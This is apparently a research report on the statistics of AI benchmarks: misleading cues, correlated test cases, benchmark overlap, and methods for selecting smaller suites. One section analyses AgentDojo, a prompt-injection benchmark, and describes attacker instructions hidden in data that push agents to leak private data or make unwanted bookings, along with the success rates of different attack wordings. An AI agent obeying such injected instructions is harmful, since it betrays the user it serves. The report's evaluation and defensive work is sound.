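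Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight line is itself a warning sign. They are concerned about misleading cues, features that help a model on familiar data but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well on these images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

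Suppose one model classifies cows and camels by their shape and is right 75% of the time on any set of photographs. Another uses only the background, and is right on the 90% of ordinary photographs that show cows on grass or camels on sand. If the backgrounds still match in 80% of the photographs in a new test, the second model scores 80% and again beats the first. The test makes it look more robust, although it has learned nothing about animals. It would rank below the first model only if fewer than 75% of the backgrounds matched.

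Salaudeen and colleagues worked out when a change of data reveals reliance on a misleading cue, and found that the straight line should disappear under those conditions. In the conference version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they report that most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the line. They conclude that most of these datasets can't test what they are supposed to test.

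When researchers use the line to diagnose a particular dataset, the result depends on which models they include. If every model relied on the background equally and they differed only in how well they recognised shapes, their scores could still form a line after the backgrounds changed. All the models would score lower, but in the same order. A line is therefore good reason to suspect that the benchmark doesn't penalise models for using misleading cues, but it doesn't prove it.

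In the sequel, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. A search through thousands of images could find such groups by chance, so groups with a clear meaning are more convincing evidence. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that made better diagnoses overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity, but averaging over many similar patients had hidden this.

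### Paraphrases, translations and templates

Tests of language models can multiply in the same way. A developer might write 100 questions and use a program to write 20 paraphrases of each, making 2,000 cases. If results on paraphrases of the same question correlate at 0.8, each set of 20 is equivalent to about 1.2 independent questions under Kish's formula, and all 2,000 cases are equivalent to about 123. The paraphrases provide good evidence on whether wording affects the model, but they add little to the evidence the original 100 questions gave about how it handles other questions.

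The ten language versions of an MGSM math problem together gave nearly as much information as three separate problems, judging by the clustered standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. This fits with models sometimes solving a problem in one language and failing it in another. But a model that misunderstands percentages would probably do so in most of the ten languages, and translating a suite that has no percentage problems would not reveal the error.

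The difference is largest when a system makes no mistakes. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 problems from ten templates by changing names and numbers, and a model solves all of them. If the problems were independent, the developer could rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model either solves every problem from a template or fails every one, the test provides only ten independent results. The developer could then rule out only a failure rate above 26% across templates in general, since a model that fails on 26% of them has a 5% chance of solving all ten.

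### AgentDojo's 629 cases

Tests of agents often combine two lists. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this to test resistance to prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. While doing an ordinary task for a user, such as summarising a calendar, the agent comes across an attacker's instruction to do something harmful, such as sending private data to a stranger. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's goal within each of its four simulated environments, which produced 629 cases from 97 tasks and 27 goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of cases at over 900.

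Statisticians call this a crossed design. Cases with the same user task may have similar results, and so may cases with the same goal. With *m* user tasks and *n* goals, the variance of the average result is

*U*/*m* + *G*/*n* + *E*/(*mn*).

Here *U* is the variance from differences between user tasks, *G* is the variance from differences between goals, and *E* is all other variance, including chance and the effects of particular combinations. Only the *E* term shrinks in proportion to the number of cases. Adding user tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few goals.

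The table shows what this could mean for AgentDojo if user tasks account for 10% of the variance, goals for 30% and everything else for 60%. These shares are illustrative, not measured.

| Environment | User tasks | Goals | Cases | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 18 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 14 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 19 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 23 |
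| All four | 97 | 27 | 629 | 67 |

Banking has 96 fewer cases than Workspace but provides more information because it has more goals. Adding eight goals to Workspace would create 320 new cases and raise its equivalent number from 18 to 40, while adding 53 user tasks would create nearly as many cases but raise it only to 19.

The total depends heavily on the assumed shares. If tasks and goals each accounted for only 5% of the variance, the 629 cases would be equivalent to about 240 independent ones. If goals accounted for 60% and tasks for 10%, the figure would be 37. Debenedetti and colleagues released all their models' outputs, so anyone could estimate the real shares.

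The published margins of error match those for 629 independent results. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of cases, with a published margin of 3.9 points. Under the assumptions in the table, the margin would be about 12 points. The margin for the agents' success without any attack requires no assumption about shares, because that result depends only on the 97 user tasks. GPT-4o's published margin for this result is 3.6 points, but with 97 tasks it would be about 9. These wider margins apply to conclusions about new tasks and goals. A paired comparison of two agents on the same cases can be more precise.

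A single cause can produce many passes. One goal in the Travel environment requires the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal information. GPT-4o often carried out one of these harmful actions but never both, so this goal contributed 20 passes, one for each user task. Cohere's Command R+ passed 99% of all attack cases, but it completed only 25% of its ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues note that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works, so most of Command R+'s 623 passes may reflect incompetence more than resistance.

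All 629 cases also use the same wording for the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on GPT-4o. Three succeeded between 3.7% and 5.7% of the time, while the fourth succeeded 47.7% of the time. A developer who used only those three would have seen the agent pass 95% of 1,887 tests and thought it far safer than it was.

However, the weaker wordings worked in some cases where the strongest failed. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the four wordings worked, the rate rose from 47.7% for the strongest alone to 57.6%. Some of the increase may be luck, since an agent's behaviour can vary between attempts, and repeating the strongest wording might also have produced extra successes.

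Defences that developers checked only against a fixed set of similar attacks have done worse against tests designed for those defences. Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that researchers can keep adding new attacks and defences.

### When similar tests are enough

A developer could reply that many claims are narrow, and that narrow claims need similar tests. This is right if the system will face inputs like those in the tests. If a company uses a model to read one type of invoice, a thousand invoices of that type are better evidence than a varied suite that includes ten. Miller and colleagues explain that low error on a test set supports a prediction about new examples from exactly the same source.

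"Exactly the same source" is a strict condition. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate*, accuracy on the new ImageNet set fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the models ranked in almost the same order. The original test supported a narrow claim about which model was better, but not one about how accurate each would be on apparently similar images.

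The reply is weakest for security, because an attacker chooses the system's inputs. A developer can accurately report that an agent resisted one message across 629 combinations of tasks and goals, but users need to know what will happen when an attacker sees that message fail and writes another.

In Mintun and colleagues' study of image recognition, the overstatement ranged from about one and a half times for AutoAugment to eight times for Patch Gaussian. Neither that study nor *AgentDojo* measures the overstatement for agents, and the estimates above for AgentDojo depend on assumed shares of variance. Researchers could measure it for agents by adapting Mintun and colleagues' design. They would write a second set of goals and messages as unlike the first as possible, adjust the difficulty until an undefended agent resisted both sets equally often, and then compare how much a defence helped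 on each.

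## How does overlap change rankings, and how can a suite be improved?

Overlap changes a ranking by giving extra weight to abilities that several benchmarks test. The effect depends on how much the other benchmarks disagree with the overlapping ones and on how close the models' scores are.

### Changing the weights

Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks on the second Open LLM Leaderboard and counted how often the model that leads under equal weights lost first place. They repeated the test with weights closer to or further from equal. The first column shows the standard deviation of each weight around one sixth.

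| Typical deviation from equal weight | Draws in which the top model changed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 points | 19% |
| 14 points | 38% |
| 29 points | 63% |

The 38% figure comes from treating every possible set of weights as equally likely. Many of these sets are lopsided, and the largest of the six weights averages 41%. For people who disagree only mildly about the weights, 12% is a better estimate. In the 38% case, 23 models reached first place, but some may be near-copies of one another, and swaps between those matter little.

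Overlap by itself makes a ranking more stable, although Sha and Zhao attribute this fragility to redundancy. If all six benchmarks ranked the models identically, no set of weights could change the leader. The leader changes with the weights because the benchmarks disagree. For instance, the model that wins under equal weights ranks only 441st on MATH. Overlap influences which of the disagreeing benchmarks determine the leader.

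Removing MMLU-Pro barely changed the participation ratio, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places. A benchmark can therefore add almost nothing to an effective number and still affect the ranking, because it adds weight to whatever it measures in common with other benchmarks.

Sha and Zhao also searched for the four benchmarks that best reproduce the full ranking. The best set included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, the most similar pair on the leaderboard, probably because the six-benchmark average counts their overlap twice. Matching the full ranking is therefore a poor test of a smaller suite meant to remove double counting.

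Navasardyan and Davtyan measured double counting more directly by merging two pairs of similar physical-AI benchmarks, which moved 22 of 51 models three or more places in the ranking. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose eight.

The pair of pointing benchmarks probably caused most of these moves. Models' scores vary so much on these two benchmarks that they account for about 28% of the combined spread (the sum of the standard deviations) in an average of raw scores. Merging them cuts that share to about 17%. The study does not report how far models would move if two unrelated pairs were merged, so overlap may not explain all 22 moves.

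### Splitting a suite in half

Wang tested how much a ranking depends on which benchmarks a suite includes. In each of 500 trials, Wang divided 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six and ranked the same 148 models on each set. The two rankings had different leaders in 92% of trials, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed.

If the two halves had been unrelated, their leaders would have differed 99% of the time and 4.83 of the top five models would have changed on average. The halves therefore produce fairly similar groups of top models, but seldom the same leader. The top two models' averages on the full suite were only 0.07 standardised units apart, so small differences between the halves could easily reverse their order. An average of all 12 benchmarks should also be more stable than an average of six.

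Wang also gives a theorem that limits how much two models with matching scores can differ. It assumes that a model's abilities form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, in a high-dimensional space. Each benchmark is assumed to measure the shape's width in one direction, with scores that respond almost linearly to changes in ability. The models can then differ in directions between those the benchmarks measure. With an effective number of 5, halving the limit on these differences takes 16 times as many benchmarks.

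Wang calculates that two models with matching scores on the 12 benchmarks could differ by up to 27.6 units, 385 times the gap between the top two, and concludes that the ranking is indeterminate. But in the theorem, every shape lies inside a ball with a radius of 7.3 units, so no two can be more than 14.6 units apart, and a limit of 27.6 rules nothing out. The random splits are much better evidence that the top of the ranking is unstable.

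### How well can one average represent two tests?

As noted earlier, an average's correlations with two tests cannot both exceed √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the tests. We can see why by treating each test's standardised scores as an arrow. The correlation between two tests is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the arrows of perfectly correlated tests point the same way and those of uncorrelated tests are at right angles.

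A positively weighted average of the two tests points between them. If the arrows are at an angle θ, the average's angles to the two tests add up to θ, so at least one is θ/2 or more. The best compromise points halfway, which requires equal weights. Its correlation with each test is cos(θ/2), which equals √((1 + ρ)/2) by the half-angle formula, since ρ = cos θ.

Sha and Zhao prove the limit only for averages of the two tests, but it still holds when other tests are included, because an arrow outside the plane of the first two makes angles with them that add up to more than θ. Sha and Zhao were also right to apply the limit to rank correlations, which are ordinary correlations between ranks.

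In a larger suite where every pair of *k* tests correlates at *r*, the equally weighted average correlates with each test at √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*). For six tests, this is 0.91 when *r* is 0.8 and 0.41 when the tests are uncorrelated, so the average of a more varied suite is a poorer predictor of scores on any one test.

### Variety and stability

Varied suites also tend to have less stable rankings. According to Sha and Zhao, Zhang and Hardt (2024) analysed this trade-off using social choice theory, which studies ways of combining votes. When tests disagree, the combined ranking becomes sensitive to changes that should be irrelevant, such as the addition of weaker models. This invented example ranks models by their average rank across three tests.

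| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| W | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

Y leads, but without Z and W, X would rank second on the third test and beat Y with an average rank of 1.33. Including two models that lose overall therefore changes the winner. This could not happen if all three tests ranked the models in the same order.

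These reversals can happen only when a model's average depends on the other models' scores, as it does with ranks or standardised scores. With such averages, 98% of Wang's random draws of 12 models produced at least one reversal. Averages of raw scores avoid the problem but give more influence to tests with widely varying scores, such as the pointing benchmarks.

Across eight benchmarks, those with higher participation ratios tended to need more of their tasks to reproduce their own full rankings (correlation 0.64). Sha and Zhao cite this correlation in their discussion when they say that benchmarks with high ratios produce more robust rankings. That claim seems to contradict the trade-off, but the correlation does not show it.

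Stability alone is not a reason to prefer similar tests, because twenty copies of one benchmark would produce a perfectly stable ranking but measure no more than one copy does.

### Merging or down-weighting similar tests

Merging similar tests removes their extra weight but keeps the benefit of averaging out their noise, which deleting one of them would lose. A suite's authors could do it in four steps:

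1. Find pairs of benchmarks with high correlations. Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs above 0.9, but this cut-off would have missed both of the pairs that Navasardyan and Davtyan merged, which correlated at 0.88 and 0.86.
2. Check whether the agreement persists in other groups of models and after removing differences in general performance. If it disappears, the two benchmarks may test different abilities that happen to improve together.
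3. Read the tasks and decide whether they are meant to measure the same thing. Sharing a label is not enough. For 17 of the 54 benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, results on other benchmarks gave better predictions than results on the benchmark's own tasks.
4. Rescale the scores to the same spread and average them into one column. Giving each of three similar tests a third of one share has the same effect.

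Merging overlapping benchmarks makes the weights a deliberate choice. Suite designers who want mathematics to count three times as much as instruction following can still give it that weight openly. But merging may not improve predictions. Lin and Lin's scheme for down-weighting similar benchmarks predicted held-out results no better than equal weights did.

### Profiles, ranges and tied groups

Another remedy is to publish a profile, with one score for each group of similar tests. For the invented table at the start of this report, a profile would have an academic score and an instructions score. It would show that model D is best at following instructions but second to last in academic subjects, which readers can't tell from its average.

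Authors who want an overall ranking can publish a range of ranks for each model to show which comparisons depend on the weights. In that example, if readers want instructions to count for between 25% and 50% of the total, A is always first and E is always last, but B and D can each be anywhere from second to fourth.

Wang recommends grouping models that the tests cannot reliably separate, and sorts the top 20 into two tied groups of ten. The grouping relies on a very uncertain estimate of how often unmeasured abilities would reverse the order of two models. In one of Wang's simulations, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on how those abilities were distributed. Wang writes in the main text that an even distribution produces the fewest reversals, but in this simulation it produced the most.

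Tied groups also create artificial boundaries. The tenth and eleventh models may be nearly equal even though they fall in different groups. Ranges avoid this because neighbouring models' ranges can overlap.

### Choosing tests by what each adds

Suite designers can also choose a smaller set of tests. Most methods are greedy, meaning they select one test at a time, picking whichever adds most to those already chosen. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their five benchmarks this way. Methods differ in how they define what a test adds.

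Navasardyan and Davtyan calculate a benchmark's value by multiplying the Gini coefficient of its scores (the average gap between two models divided by twice the mean score) by 1 − R², the share of its variation that the benchmarks already chosen do not explain. Their method first picks RefSpatial-Bench, one of the two pointing benchmarks, because it has the highest Gini coefficient, 0.343. Where2Place, the other pointing benchmark, has the second highest, 0.265. But by the fifth step, the chosen benchmarks explain 78% of its variation, so its value falls to 0.265 × 0.217, or 0.058.

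The first four picks are RefSpatial-Bench, MindCube (spatial reasoning from several views), VSI-Bench and BLINK. Together they have 78.5% of the total value that the method assigns to all 12 benchmarks. This percentage does not measure how well the four predict the other eight.

The result also depends on whether benchmarks report accuracy or error rates. Switching from accuracy to error rates would keep the gaps between models the same but change the means. RefSpatial-Bench's Gini coefficient would fall to 0.146, and the method would start with SAT, a test of dynamic spatial reasoning, whose coefficient would be 0.212.

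The starting benchmark also affects the selection. When Navasardyan and Davtyan forced the method to start with Where2Place, it still picked RefSpatial-Bench fourth, although the first three picks explained 75% of the variation in RefSpatial-Bench scores. A benchmark with widely spread scores can therefore be picked despite overlapping heavily with earlier picks.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares several other rules. Entropy selection adds the benchmark that the chosen ones predict worst. Facility location favors benchmarks that represent others. It gives every benchmark in the suite a coverage score, equal to its highest correlation with any chosen benchmark, and adds the candidate that raises total coverage most. Negative correlations count as zero, and a chosen benchmark scores 1.

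Sha and Zhao propose adding whichever test raises the participation ratio most, but this rule can favor a test whose scores are just noise. Suppose a suite has six tests with equal spread, and Algebra is picked first. Programming correlates with Algebra at 0.5. Three other tests correlate with Algebra at 0.4, with Programming at 0.7 and with one another at 0.5. The sixth test gives random scores that correlate with nothing. The table shows the value of two candidates for the second pick under each rule.

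| Rule | Programming | Random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variation (physical-AI rule with equal Gini coefficients, or entropy) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Participation ratio of the chosen pair | 1.6 | 2 |
| Facility location | 1.4 | 1 |

Only facility location picks Programming, which raises its own coverage by 0.5 and that of three other tests by 0.3 each. But it would pick the random test third, because the other tests are fairly well covered by then and the random test still adds a full point by covering itself. Authors should therefore check that benchmarks are reliable before using any of these rules.

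Sha and Zhao's results suggest that noise is a real problem. Their method picked 50 BigCodeBench tasks with a participation ratio of 37.8. Their formula for random results gives almost the same value for 50 tasks and 153 models: 50 × 153/203, or 37.7. The correlations between the chosen tasks were therefore no larger than chance would produce.

Sha and Zhao also report a ratio of only 4.2 for 50 tasks picked at random. This is hard to reconcile with the full benchmark's ratio of 28.9, which implies about 19 for a random 50, so the method's advantage is probably smaller than it looks. The tasks chosen by the method did contain some information, because they ordered about 92% of model pairs the same way as the full benchmark. A selection based on item response theory did equally well.

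### Do the chosen tests predict the rest?

Smola tested the rules on 11 score matrices, using each rule to choose benchmarks based on one group of models. Other models' scores on those benchmarks were then used to predict their remaining scores. The table shows the share of variation the predictions explained with five chosen benchmarks. A negative value means the predictions were worse than guessing each benchmark's average.

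| Score matrix | Facility location | Entropy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks from BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15 of 32 combinations of matrix and number of benchmarks, and never significantly worse. A rule that directly maximises explained variation did about as well as facility location. An earlier version of Smola's paper recommended mutual information, which measures how much the chosen scores reduce uncertainty about the rest. Smola withdrew that advice after finding that the comparison depended on how rounding errors broke a tie.

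Facility location beat random choice in only half of the combinations. On the BenchPress matrix, no rule was significantly better than random, because too few models had been scored on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations. This is a reason to be cautious about any short list of benchmarks drawn from sparse public data.

Careful selection helps most when a suite is very small. With two benchmarks, Wang's greedy method ordered about 85% of model pairs the same way as the full suite, compared with 76% for random selection. With four benchmarks, the figures were 84% and 83%.

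Accounting for each subject's length can matter more than the choice of selection rule. With a budget of 1% of MMLU's questions, facility location explained 84% of the variation when Smola took length into account and 37% when Smola ignored it. Random choice explained 71%.

A selection also covers only the kinds of test considered when choosing it. When Smola left one type of text-embedding task out of the selection process, the chosen benchmarks predicted scores on that type no better than a random set did.

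### The problem of stronger models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) present the main challenge to selection methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They tested 11 methods of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from 50 of its questions, using 19 benchmarks with results from at least 84 models each. They first fitted each method on a random three quarters of the models and tested it on the rest, then fitted it on the weakest half and tested it on the strongest 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points for five methods.

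| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory with clustered questions | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, a regression that predicted the full score from a random sample of questions beat most of the methods that chose questions carefully. Learning how the sampled answers relate to the full score mattered more than picking the right questions. On stronger models, every method except the plain average became less accurate, and the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average.

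Even with 200 questions, the regression's error on stronger models was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. An error that remains this large is systematic and not just noise. The regression probably learned a relationship from weak models that did not hold for strong ones.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) avoids most of this error by using predictions only to correct the sample average. It predicts the new model's result on every question from older models' results, then checks whether the sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 sampled questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. If the predictions average 55% on the sample and 50% on the other 950 questions, the sample was probably too easy. The predictions average 50.25% on the full benchmark, 4.75 points lower than on the sample, so AIPW subtracts 4.75 points from the model's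 60% and estimates a score of 55.25%.

For stronger models, AIPW reduced the plain average's error by 12.6% with 50 questions but only 2.3% with 200. Simply doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 questions reduced the error to 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50.

These results concern choosing questions within a benchmark, and choosing whole benchmarks may work better. Smola chose five benchmarks using older models and predicted newer models' scores on the rest. Of the rules tested, facility location predicted best on two leaderboards and came close to the best on a third. However, each result comes from a single split of the models by date, and the best rule may still predict inaccurately. A developer could use a short suite for routine checks and run the full suite on each new generation of models.

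### What a suite's authors should publish

To let others check for overlap and choose their own weights, a suite's authors should publish:

- **The full score matrix**, if possible with every model's result on every question and attempt. Authors should leave missing scores blank, since an average that skips them can favour models that did not take the hardest tests.
- **Details of each model and test run**, including the model's version, developer and base model, the harness and the date. Readers need these to group related models and compare like with like.
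- **The reliability of each benchmark**, measured with repeated runs and different prompts, so that readers can tell distinctive benchmarks from noisy ones.
- **Correlations between benchmarks**, with the number of models behind each one. An effective number should come with its formula and the value for random data of the same shape. Sha and Zhao recommend recalculating it every quarter as new models appear.
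- **The reason for each weight**, along with each model's scores by group of tests and its range of ranks under other reasonable weights.
- **The method for shortening the suite**, if the authors did so, with a list of what they left out and the prediction errors for models released later. Smola suggests keeping some benchmarks mandatory and running the full suite periodically, so that developers do not tune their models to the short version.
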